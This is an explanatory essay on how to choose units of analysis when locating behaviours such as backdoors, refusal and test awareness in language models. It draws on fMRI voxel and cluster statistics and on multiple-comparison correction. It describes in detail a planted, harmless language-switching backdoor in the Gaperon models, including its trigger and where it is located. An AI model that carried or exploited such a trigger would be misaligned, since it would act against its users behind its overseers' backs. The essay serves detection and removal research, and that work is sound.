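# Choosing the Unit of Analysis When Locating Safety-Relevant Behaviour in Neural Networks

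## What it means to locate a behaviour, and in which units

To locate a behaviour in a neural network is to claim that it depends more on some named parts of the network than on the rest. AI safety researchers look for the parts behind a language model's refusal of harmful requests, its planted backdoors and its awareness of being tested, because a known location gives them something to edit, monitor or remove. They first have to choose a unit of analysis, the part of the network to which each test applies. Neuroscientists who map brain activity with scanners face a similar choice, and over several decades they have learned much about how it affects their results.

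Suppose a team has to remove a backdoor from a language model. A backdoor is a hidden response to a rare input, called the trigger, without which the model behaves normally. Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, contains two harmless examples that its developers planted during training. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three other words make it continue in German. The team could look for single neurons that respond to the Latin words, for attention heads, for the layer where the model switches to French, or for a circuit linking several such parts. Researchers at the French institute Inria have searched these models three times, using a different unit each time, and each search ended at a different kind of location.

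### The parts of a network

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaperon-8B, in which this list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their output to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

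The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads that work in parallel, with 32 per layer and 1,024 in the whole model. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds the weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at the current position.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the stream x into a longer list of hidden activations a₁(x), a₂(x) and so on, and each coordinate of that list is a neuron. Every neuron has a fixed output vector v, which is as long as the stream. The output of the MLP is the sum of activation times output vector over all n neurons, plus a constant in some designs:

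MLP(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + aₙ(x)·vₙ

Setting one activation to zero therefore deletes exactly one term, so neurons are convenient to test. Some papers use "neuron" more broadly. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026), a survey of the units that researchers use in causal work on language models, counts any coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, and *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) extends the term to the outputs of weight matrices outside the MLP.

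Image networks are often convolutional: each small filter slides across the whole image, and its responses at all positions form one channel. Filters can also slide along a one-dimensional sequence. In a simulation in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), each filter matches one eight-letter DNA motif and produces an activation at every position of a longer sequence. A channel, like a neuron, is part of a layer. It is the closest convolutional counterpart to an MLP neuron, which also applies the same weights at every position.

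A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations that researchers treat as one unit. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, but most directions combine several neurons. Researchers turned to directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A layer may hold more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction spread over many neurons.

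There are infinitely many possible directions, so researchers need a way to narrow the search. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Another is a transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input in the same sparse way. The directions found by this training are called learned features, and there are finitely many of them. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that researchers believe together produce a behaviour. It can contain any of the other units and usually spans several layers.

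Mueller and colleagues compare what each unit makes easy and hard. The counts below are for Gaperon-8B. The neuron count assumes 1.5 to 4 neurons per stream entry, the range the survey gives as typical.

| Unit | Number | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | Few enough to test every one, even with slow methods | Mixes many concepts, so a change is hard to confine |
| Attention head | 1,024 | Easy to list; tracks relations between tokens | Almost always polysemantic; other heads may compensate for its loss |
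| MLP neuron | About 200,000 to 520,000 | Fine-grained and still possible to list | Often polysemantic; slow to test one by one in large models |
| Direction | Infinite | Fine-grained, often interpretable, allows precise control | Usually needs training to find, and may not reflect what the model itself computes |

### Voxels, clusters and regions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen. When nerve cells in one place become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there, which changes the magnetic signal the scanner detects. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães et al., 2016) describes this as an indirect measure of neural activity. The response peaks about five or six seconds after the stimulus and is typically 1% of the baseline signal or less.

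The smallest unit in a brain scan is the voxel, a small cube of tissue typically 3 millimetres on each side. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that each contains about a million brain cells. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* gives one to two million neurons and other cells, but for a voxel of about one cubic millimetre, so these figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. According to *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a typical brain contained about 150,000 voxels at the resolution of the best scanners of 2004. That is not far below the number of neurons in Gaperon-8B.

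In a simple fMRI experiment, a person lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds, and lies still again. Researchers compare the signal during the task with the signal at rest, separately for every voxel. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a 2012 review, describes this analysis as the gold standard of the field.

The coloured blobs in published brain images are clusters, which are connected groups of perhaps tens or hundreds of voxels that all pass a preset threshold. The experiment's own data determine a cluster's outline. Researchers define a region, such as the primary visual cortex, on other grounds, usually anatomy or an earlier experiment. The nearest counterpart to a region in a neural network is a layer, whose boundaries are also fixed before any test.

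### Three meanings of "located"

When researchers report that they have located a behaviour, they may be making any of three claims, and these need different evidence.

The weakest localisation claim is that a unit's activity predicts the behaviour. An ordinary fMRI result supports this kind of claim, since it links a voxel's signal to a task without showing what would happen if the tissue were missing. In networks, researchers often test the claim with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Mueller and colleagues warn that probes can return many false positives, because activations may correlate with a concept even if the model does not use them to compute it.

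The causal claim is that changing the unit changes the behaviour. The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers replace a unit's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs and see what changes. According to the survey, using the average is more principled, because a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero, so zero may be a value the rest of the network doesn't normally receive.

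Activation patching takes the replacement value from another input instead. Kulumba and colleagues ran Gaperon-8B on an English text with the French trigger (the clean run), then on the same text with noise in place of the trigger (the corrupt run). In a third run they repeated the corrupt input but copied in the activation of one component from the clean run. Writing D for the average score of French tokens minus that of English tokens, they measured

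recovery = (D patched − D corrupt) / (D clean − D corrupt) × 100%

Recovery of 100% means that a component restores the whole switch to French by itself. In layers 3 to 6, where the model assembles the trigger words into one signal, no head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest heads together recovered 20 to 25%. The last layer's MLP recovered about 62%. A team that tested only early heads would have found weak candidates and missed the strong one that testing MLPs layer by layer would have revealed.

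The recovery figure also depends on how the corrupt run destroys the trigger. Restoring the whole residual stream at layer 3, at the trigger's last token, gave 1% recovery when the corrupt run used noise and 47% when it replaced the trigger with common English words. At the layers checked from layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

A feature can predict a behaviour without causing it, or cause it without predicting it well. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and scored each learned feature by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for telling triggered prompts from controls. At layer 15, one feature in the attention output scored a perfect 1.0 for the French trigger. Yet ablating the selected features of that autoencoder did not reduce the French output, and adding them one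 at a time to ordinary English prompts produced French at most 1% of the time. In the residual stream at the same layer, however, ablating the selected features in the strongest run cut French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

Ablation in the residual stream reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but in layer-by-layer tests no single feature induced German more than 1% of the time. Whether an intervention can suppress a behaviour and whether one can induce it are separate causal questions, so each needs its own evidence.

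Conversely, a probe can miss information that the model uses. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes on ordinary French and English sentences, and between about layers 17 and 26 these probes classified triggered text as English. Yet the trigger signal was still present, because corrupting the residual stream at the trigger's last token in any of those layers stopped the model from switching language. A better-targeted detector could also read the signal. Using an autoencoder trained on text with extra triggered examples, Antoun and colleagues found that the best feature at layer 26 detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.96. A failed probe is therefore evidence against the particular encoding it was trained on, but it is only weak evidence about whether the information is present in another form.

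The strongest claim is that the behaviour depends on this unit and not on others. Establishing it requires intervening on the other units too. Compensation makes this harder. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers disable one attention head, other heads can perform its function, so a weak ablation effect does not prove that the head did not contribute to the behaviour.

The residual stream at the last token of the trigger comes close to being an exclusive location for the Gaperon backdoor. Corrupting it at any single layer removed at least about 95% of the effect. In the final layers, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens together made almost no difference. But the stream at that position also carries everything else the model uses to predict the next word, and corrupting it could also turn the output into nonsense.

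A unit that one behaviour depends on may thus also be needed for many others, in which case it lacks what the survey calls selectivity. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured selectivity for attention heads in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They ranked heads by their patching effect for the trigger and again for ordinary French or German text, then compared the top ten of each list by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads the lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43 across models and languages, or three to six shared heads out of ten, whereas random selection would give less than 0.01. Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text both with and without the trigger, but had no significant effect for French in the two larger models.

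Monitoring needs only the predictive claim, if it holds on inputs unlike those in the original search. The attention feature with the perfect score would be enough for an alarm on the Gaperon trigger, even though it controls nothing. Editing needs the causal claim to hold in the direction of the intended change, and the edit must be selective enough to leave other behaviour unchanged. Removal also needs the exclusive claim, since any second route would leave the backdoor working. The team in the example would do best to start from features in the residual stream, but would still have to check what else those features do.

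### How far the comparison with the brain holds

An fMRI voxel pools a very large number of cells, and the scanner measures their activity indirectly and with noise. *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis* points out that cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines of the same orientation sit in columns about half a millimetre wide, so a typical voxel spans about six columns side by side. *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, a study of songbirds, adds that fMRI can detect a preference for a stimulus only if many neurons in one place share it, so the method supports no conclusion about single neurons.

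Most of these obstacles do not arise in neural networks. Researchers can read every activation exactly, rerun the same input repeatedly, and change any unit, so they can routinely run causal tests, which a scan alone cannot provide. Unlike in a brain, though, neighbouring neurons in an MLP need not do related work. A polysemantic neuron also combines several concepts in one number, much as a voxel combines many cells, and measuring that number more precisely does not separate them.

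The sampling error that remains comes mainly from the choice of prompts. In the patching experiments of Kulumba and colleagues, the attention part of layer 17 had an average recovery of 22%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across 100 prompts. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the average is fairly reliable for further prompts from the same source. The effect on any one prompt is much less predictable, and the researchers suspect that certain heads matter strongly for only some inputs. Prompts of another kind could also shift the average. In addition, a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that look important only by chance.

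## Testing every unit separately: voxelwise inference and multiple comparisons

The number of neurons that look important by chance depends on how many neurons researchers test and how strict each test is. Brain imaging researchers met this problem early, when they tested voxels one by one, and the same arithmetic applies to neurons, attention heads and layers.

### From a scan to a map

Researchers first correct the images for head movement, fit each person's brain to a common coordinate system and blur the result slightly. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, estimate that a whole-brain scan with 3-millimetre voxels then requires about 50,000 separate tests.

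Each test starts from a prediction. In an experiment that alternates between task and rest, the prediction is 1 during the task and 0 during rest, delayed and smoothed to match the slow response of the blood. If x(t) is this predicted time course and y(t) the signal from one voxel, the model for that voxel is

y(t) = β·x(t) + nuisance terms + error

The nuisance terms absorb changes unrelated to the task, such as slow drift in the scanner. The coefficient β measures how strongly the voxel follows the prediction. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019) explain in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* that this approach finds only responses whose timing researchers can predict in advance.

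The software estimates each voxel's response, β, and divides the estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get the t statistic. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this large if the true β were zero. Researchers choose a threshold, often p < 0.001, colour the voxels below it, and publish the map.

The test is simpler for a neural network, with neurons in place of voxels and prompts in place of time points. Researchers run the network on two sets of prompts, for example harmful and harmless requests, and record each neuron's activation on every prompt. A neuron's t statistic is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard error of that difference.

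### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, ran the voxelwise analysis on a subject with no brain activity at all. They put a dead salmon, about 18 inches long and weighing 3.8 pounds, into a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The salmon's task was to decide what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest, and the scanner recorded 140 images of the whole volume. (The original poster gives the number of photographs as 15; the later journal article gives 48, in 12 blocks of four.)

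The researchers fitted the usual model and kept voxels with t above 3.15 (p < 0.001) that occurred in groups of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

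At p < 0.001, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives on average, so 16 is high. Two features of the analysis may explain the excess. The researchers had smoothed the images, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and tended to cross the threshold together, which makes the number of false positives vary more from scan to scan. They also did not correct for the similarity between successive images, an omission that usually makes standard errors too small.

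Correction for multiple comparisons was common in 2008 but far from universal. In the journal version of their study, Bennett and colleagues report that 193 of 260 relevant articles in *NeuroImage* (74%) used it, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained BERT model with random weights. They correlated components of its activations with whether each review was positive, and some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. The researchers expect a correction for multiple tests to remove these results. They expect certain larger effects to survive the correction, and those require comparison with a random network.

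### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. If no unit has a real effect and m independent tests each use a threshold α, this probability is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. For 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, it is 99.97%.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. The share counts as zero when nothing is declared positive. If no real effects exist, every positive is false, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive. Otherwise it is the same or lower, so a procedure that limits only the false discovery rate can usually detect more real effects.

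Which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the false discovery rate for screening, where a second experiment will check the candidates and a few false leads do little harm. It therefore suits a list of neurons for later ablation. The family-wise rate is better for a claim that one particular head carries a backdoor, because a single false positive would make that claim wrong.

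### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni rule divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05 over m tests, it counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/m. Each test then has at most a 0.05/m chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most 0.05. This holds however the tests depend on each other, provided each p-value is valid.

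The rule loses sensitivity when tests are correlated. Neighbouring voxels carry much of the same signal, so 50,000 voxels amount to far fewer independent chances of error, but the rule corrects for all 50,000. Neurons in one layer all read the same residual stream, so their activations can be correlated too.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level q. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the last position i where the p-value is at most q·i/m, and declare that result and all those before it positive.

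Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate it with a trial that made 15 comparisons between two treatments for heart attack. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, the fourth being for deaths in hospital. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so only the first three pass. The new procedure's threshold for the fourth p-value is 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013, so it passes too.

The reasoning behind the rule also explains the salmon result. At a threshold α, we expect at most about α·m false positives, so dividing α·m by the number of positives estimates the share that are false. For the salmon, this is about 8/16, or one half, so it is unsurprising that nothing survived at a false discovery rate of 25%.

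The 1995 proof covers independent tests, and Benjamini and Yekutieli later extended it to some kinds of positive correlation. The guarantee holds on average over repeated experiments, so any single list may contain a larger share of false positives. It also applies to the whole list, so if researchers then pick out the neurons in one interesting layer, the share of false positives among those may be higher.

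**Permutation of the maximum statistic** uses the data to estimate how large the largest chance result tends to be. To compare harmful and harmless prompts, researchers shuffle the labels at random, recompute t for every neuron and record only the largest absolute value. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, counting the original labelling as one repetition. The threshold for every neuron is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed.

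This controls the family-wise error rate because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* argues, a false positive occurs somewhere exactly when the largest statistic crosses the threshold. Each shuffle moves whole brain images, or whole sets of activations, so the correlations between units stay intact. The threshold is therefore usually lower than Bonferroni's when units are strongly correlated. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* found that permutation kept the error rate at its predicted level in mouse imaging data, while a method based on random field theory did not, although the benchmark was itself a permutation test.

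The maximum also saves computation. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that J shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/J. A separate permutation test on each of 458,752 neurons would therefore need more than nine million shuffles to reach Bonferroni's threshold. A thousand shuffles are enough for the maximum. The network runs only once per prompt, because shuffling changes only the labels.

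The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling must leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged if there is no effect. Successive images of one person's brain violate this assumption because each resembles the one before, so researchers usually shuffle whole people instead. Similarly, in language models, tokens from the same prompt are not exchangeable with tokens from other prompts, so researchers should shuffle whole prompts. If each harmful prompt is paired with a similarly worded harmless one, they should swap labels only within pairs.

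Winkler and colleagues also warn that the statistic needs a similar distribution at every location. If the statistic were the raw difference in activation, a few neurons with unusually large values would set the threshold for all the others. Using the t statistic reduces this problem.

### The arithmetic for Llama-3.1-8B

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP of 14,336 neurons. This gives a total of 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. The table below assumes that no unit has a real effect. The fourth column also assumes that the tests are independent, and the last column gives the absolute t-value needed for significance in a two-sided test after Bonferroni correction when there are many prompts.

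| Unit | Tests | False positives expected at p < 0.001 | Chance of at least one | Bonferroni threshold for 0.05 | t needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | 459 | Nearly 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 1 | 64% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 |
| Layer | 32 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.0016 | 3.2 |

If a team reports 400 "backdoor neurons" at p < 0.001, that is thus no more than we would expect by chance. Four layers at the same threshold would be more than we would expect by chance, but the effect detected may not be the backdoor.

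The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold rises with the number of neurons that pass. If 1,000 neurons pass at q = 0.05, the largest accepted p-value can be as high as 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the Bonferroni threshold. If half of all neurons pass, it can be as high as 0.025.

The number of neurons depends on how a study defines them. Llama and Qwen models use a gated MLP, which computes each hidden activation by passing a "gate" value through a nonlinear function and multiplying the result by an "up" value. Some studies count each product as one neuron, as the table does. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which looks for refusal neurons under false discovery control, counts the gate and up values separately, so Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 candidates instead of 530,432. The same rule would give Llama-3.1-8B 917,504 neurons and 918 expected false positives at p < 0.001.

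Other definitions of a neuron give different totals. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 135,168 neurons in OLMo-7B, a model of similar size to Llama-3.1-8B. This is 4,096 neurons, the width of the residual stream, in each of 33 layers. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) includes parts of the attention layers, which adds 393,216 neurons to the 737,280 in the MLPs of Gemma-3-12B.

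Counting gate and up values as separate neurons doubles the number of neurons in Llama, but raises the t needed for a corrected test only from about 5.3 to 5.4. It matters more for interpreting a positive result. In a gated MLP, setting either the gate or the up value to zero makes their product zero, so two "neurons" on a list of results can represent the same ablation. The definition of a neuron can also change what a search finds. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) selected the 3,000 neurons most associated with a type of fact and deactivated them. Deactivating neurons selected only from up values changed the model's accuracy little, while deactivating those selected only from gate values gave results similar to the paper's main analysis.

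### What a coarser unit does and does not improve

Testing layers instead of neurons cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 14,000, but the t value needed for significance falls only from 5.3 to 3.2. Since t grows with the square root of the number of prompts, a neuron needs about 2.8 times as many prompts as a layer to reach significance with an equally strong effect. This difference rarely decides which unit to test when a model can process thousands of prompts in minutes. The layer's effect may also be weaker, because a summary of a whole layer can hide a few responsive neurons among thousands of others.

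After a proper correction, the family-wise error rate is at most 5% at every unit size, so testing coarser units gives no better guarantee against false positives. Positive results are also less specific, because a positive layer in Llama-3.1-8B leaves 14,336 neurons and 32 heads as possible sources.

Running fewer tests also doesn't protect against a badly matched comparison. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, a layer that tracks length will differ between the two sets. Because the difference is real, it will pass any correction for multiple comparisons and appear again with new prompts from the same sources, so the only way to remove it is to use prompts that are better matched.

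Sometimes every coarse unit tests positive. With the Gaperon trigger, for example, corrupting the residual stream at any one layer removed most of the effect. These results could all be true positives, but they don't distinguish one layer from the others.

### When almost every unit is significant

All these corrections guard against reporting effects that do not exist. With enough prompts, the problem is instead that almost every unit shows some effect. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, vocabulary and tone, so a neuron's average activation is unlikely to be exactly the same for both, and a larger sample makes ever smaller differences statistically significant.

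The size of a difference is a separate quantity. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With n prompts in each set,

t = d × √(n/2)

With 200 prompts per set, t is ten times d, so a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B needs a d of just over 0.5 to pass Bonferroni. With 20,000 per set it needs only about 0.05. A neuron with that d has a p-value of about one in ten million, but it is almost useless for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If activations follow a normal distribution, its activation is higher on a random harmful prompt than on a random harmless one only about 51.5% of the time.

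Large differences are also common. *DPN-LE* (2026), a study of how language models express personality traits, examined one layer of a LLaMA model for the trait of openness. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 8,584 had a d above 0.5 and 4,363 had a d above 1. With 250 prompts per set, all 8,584 would pass the Bonferroni threshold for the whole of Llama-3.1-8B. Openness gave the highest counts of the five traits studied, but the average across all five was still 4,135 neurons, or 28.9% of the layer, with a d above 0.8.

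*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* found that, with sensitive enough measurement, nearly all brain regions changed significantly during simple tasks, including regions that researchers didn't expect to be involved. The regions traditionally associated with each task still showed the strongest changes, so the size of the response gave information about location that significance alone did not.

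Several neural network studies rank units by effect size. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) scores neurons by Cohen's d to find those that respond differently when a model writes that it is being tested. Zhao and colleagues report that almost every neuron's activations differ significantly between harmful and harmless prompts, even with 200 prompts per set. So they rank the neurons that pass their filters by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt produces a higher activation than a random harmless one.

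The same caution applies to causal tests. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares the effects of intervening on a chosen group of neurons and on a matched random group, using 500 medical questions for each model and dataset. The smallest t was 6.25 (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the corresponding d was only about 0.4. The researchers explain that their t values are large partly because the calculation divides the variation between questions by the square root of 500. Because the chosen group is fixed, the test also doesn't measure how much the result would vary if another search had picked a different group.

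Ranking will produce a top 1,000 neurons even from a network of pure noise, so a significance test is still useful as a first filter, particularly when there are few prompts. Researchers can also test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size, chosen to suit the intended use, instead of whether it differs from zero. For example, under the same normal assumption, a neuron with a d of 1 ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 76% of the time. That may justify studying the neuron further, but it is too unreliable for flagging harmful prompts.

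## Testing groups of neighbouring voxels: clusterwise inference and its false positive rates

A weak effect spread over many neighbouring voxels can fail the test at every voxel, even though so many raised values side by side would rarely occur by chance. Clusterwise inference therefore tests the size of a connected group of voxels instead of the value at each voxel. By the 2010s it was the most common method in fMRI research, but a large check on real scans found that one popular version produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. The dispute that followed is useful to anyone who tests groups of units in a brain or a neural network.

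### From a threshold to a p-value

Researchers start from the map of t values and choose a cluster-forming threshold, usually p < 0.01 or p < 0.001, uncorrected for the number of voxels. They discard the voxels that fail it, group the remaining voxels that touch into clusters and count the voxels in each. They then work out how often chance alone would produce a cluster at least that large anywhere in the brain. This is the p-value for the cluster as a whole, and it already corrects for multiple comparisons because it covers the whole brain.

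Suppose a brain has 50,000 voxels and a patch of 60 neighbouring voxels responds weakly, with a t of 3.5 at each. With many observations, Bonferroni correction requires a t of about 4.9, so no voxel in the patch is significant on its own. But all 60 pass p < 0.001, and if chance clusters rarely exceed 40 voxels, the patch is significant as a cluster. Conversely, a single isolated voxel with a t of 5.5 passes the voxelwise test but is too small to be significant as a cluster.

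Permutation works as it does for single voxels, except that after each shuffle researchers record the size of the largest cluster instead of the largest t-value. If that size reaches 60 voxels in 12 of 1,000 shuffles, a 60-voxel cluster in the real map has a p-value of 0.012.

Random field theory replaces the shuffles with a formula, which made it attractive when computers were slow. It treats a map without any effect as a smooth random surface. From the smoothness of the noise, it predicts how many clusters should rise above the threshold (M) and how many voxels they should contain on average (s). In three dimensions, the standard approximation for a cluster of k voxels is

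q = exp(−(1.33·k/s)^(2/3))

p = 1 − exp(−M·q)

where q is the probability that a single chance cluster has at least k voxels, and p is the probability that at least one such cluster appears in the brain.

At a threshold of p < 0.001, about 50 of 50,000 voxels should pass by chance. If the estimated smoothness implies that they form ten clusters averaging five voxels, a 60-voxel cluster has a p-value of about 0.018. If the noise is really smoother, so that they form five clusters averaging ten voxels, the correct p-value is about 0.09. Underestimating the smoothness can therefore make a cluster appear significant when it is not, even if the expected number of false positive voxels is correct.

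### Scans with nothing to find

In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested these methods on public scans of 396 healthy volunteers at rest, half from Beijing and half from Cambridge. They analysed the scans as if the volunteers had been alternating between a task and rest. One pretended task lasted ten seconds at a time, another lasted thirty, and two others consisted of short events a few seconds apart.

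The researchers then drew random groups of volunteers and looked for brain activity that followed the pretend task, or for a difference in activity between two groups. No real effect should exist in either case, so they counted any significant result as a false positive. They ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of site, task, group size, smoothing and type of test, using the three most common software packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI). This came to 1.92 million analyses, which they repeated with permutation.

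The final version, published in 2016 as *Cluster failure*, added a third site, Oulu, which brought the total to 499 people. Its highest error rate was 70%, compared with 60% in the first version. The table summarises the results for an intended family-wise error rate of 5%. "Parametric" methods, such as random field theory, rely on a formula for the noise.

| Method | Share of analyses with at least one false positive |
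|---|---|
| Single voxels, parametric | About 5%, often less |
| Clusters formed at p < 0.01, parametric | Often 50% or more |
| Clusters formed at p < 0.001, parametric | Much closer to 5%, but usually above it |
| Clusters, permutation | About 5% when comparing two groups; sometimes higher for a single group |

Eklund and colleagues also tested an informal rule that many researchers had used instead of a correction. It accepts any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres, or ten small voxels, that passes p < 0.001. With most of the software, the rule produced at least one false cluster in 50 to 90% of analyses. The salmon study had deliberately used this kind of rule.

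One FSL option, FLAME1, seemed to be an exception, with error rates often below 5%. It estimates how much the true response varies between people, and the estimate can't be negative. In resting scans that variation is zero, so any error in the estimate makes the test stricter. FLAME1 lost this advantage when the researchers later compared groups that had performed a real task, which showed that its low error rate came from testing it on resting scans.

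Eklund and colleagues traced the excess of false clusters to two assumptions about how noise at different places is related. Random field theory assumes that the correlation between two voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. They measured the actual correlation by shifting 1,000 maps by 1 to 20 millimetres and comparing each with its original. The correlation had a much longer tail than the theory assumes, so distant voxels were more correlated than expected. A lenient threshold produces large clusters, whose size depends on these distant correlations. This may be why the formula worked better at p < 0.001, where clusters are smaller.

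The theory also assumes that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, but it isn't. False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline towards the back of the brain, and least often in white matter. Two independent studies could therefore report a false cluster in the same place, and most readers would take the second as a replication of the first.

### How much of the literature was affected

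News coverage made the problem sound worse than it was. In *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, Neuroskeptic (2016) collected headlines about a software "bug" that might invalidate 15 years of brain research. Neuroskeptic explains that a family-wise error rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of published activations are false, since that share also depends on how many real effects researchers study and how often studies detect those effects.

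The paper had contributed to the confusion by mentioning the roughly 40,000 fMRI studies published up to that time. Nichols wrote that he regretted the number in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on the blog of his group, NISOx, and he worked out a better one. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple comparisons, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those formed the clusters at p = 0.01 or a more lenient threshold. That leaves about 3,500 papers. Another 13,000 had made no correction, and Nichols thought those deserved more suspicion.

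The journal first declined to publish a correction because it concerned the interpretation of the results rather than their accuracy, but later agreed. The corrected text refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and emphasises weakly significant results. In 2018 the researchers repeated the estimate with a narrower count of the literature and got about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

### The argument over the cause

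Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended random field theory by arguing that the cluster test fails only at low cluster-forming thresholds, where it shouldn't be expected to work. The formulas for cluster size and the expected number of clusters are approximations that become exact only as the threshold rises. At a low threshold, separate peaks merge into one large cluster, which the approximations don't describe well. As a rule of thumb, Flandin and Friston suggest that the threshold is probably too low if clusters contain more than one peak, and they consider p < 0.001 usually high enough.

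They supported this with a reanalysis of the Beijing scans, making a thousand comparisons between two random groups of ten people. Error rates were acceptable at p < 0.001. They also objected to the tests of single groups. Every volunteer had been assigned the same pretend task with the same timing, so anything that happened at the same moment in every scan could look like a response to it. Even permutation gave too many false positives in some of these tests, which suggested to them that the scans contained a shared effect.

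The AFNI developers Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) objected mainly to the study's emphasis. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, they pointed out that the typical excess of false positives was much smaller than the highest figures, and called its conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist".

*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tested the objections about the pretended tasks by adding two designs with longer rests and two alternating tasks. One of these designs gave each person a different random order and timing. The error rates did not fall, and randomising the timing made them slightly worse, so shared timing could not explain the main result.

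However, Flandin and Friston were partly right about the single-group tests. The scans contained artefacts, especially from large veins such as the superior sagittal sinus, which runs along the top of the head. A vein lies in roughly the same place in everyone, so its signal can add up across a single group but cancels out when two groups are compared. After the researchers removed these artefacts and used two-sided tests, the permutation test gave the intended error rate at all three sites. For Oulu, they first had to retrain the cleaning software on that site's scans. The same cleaning did not fix FSL's parametric test.

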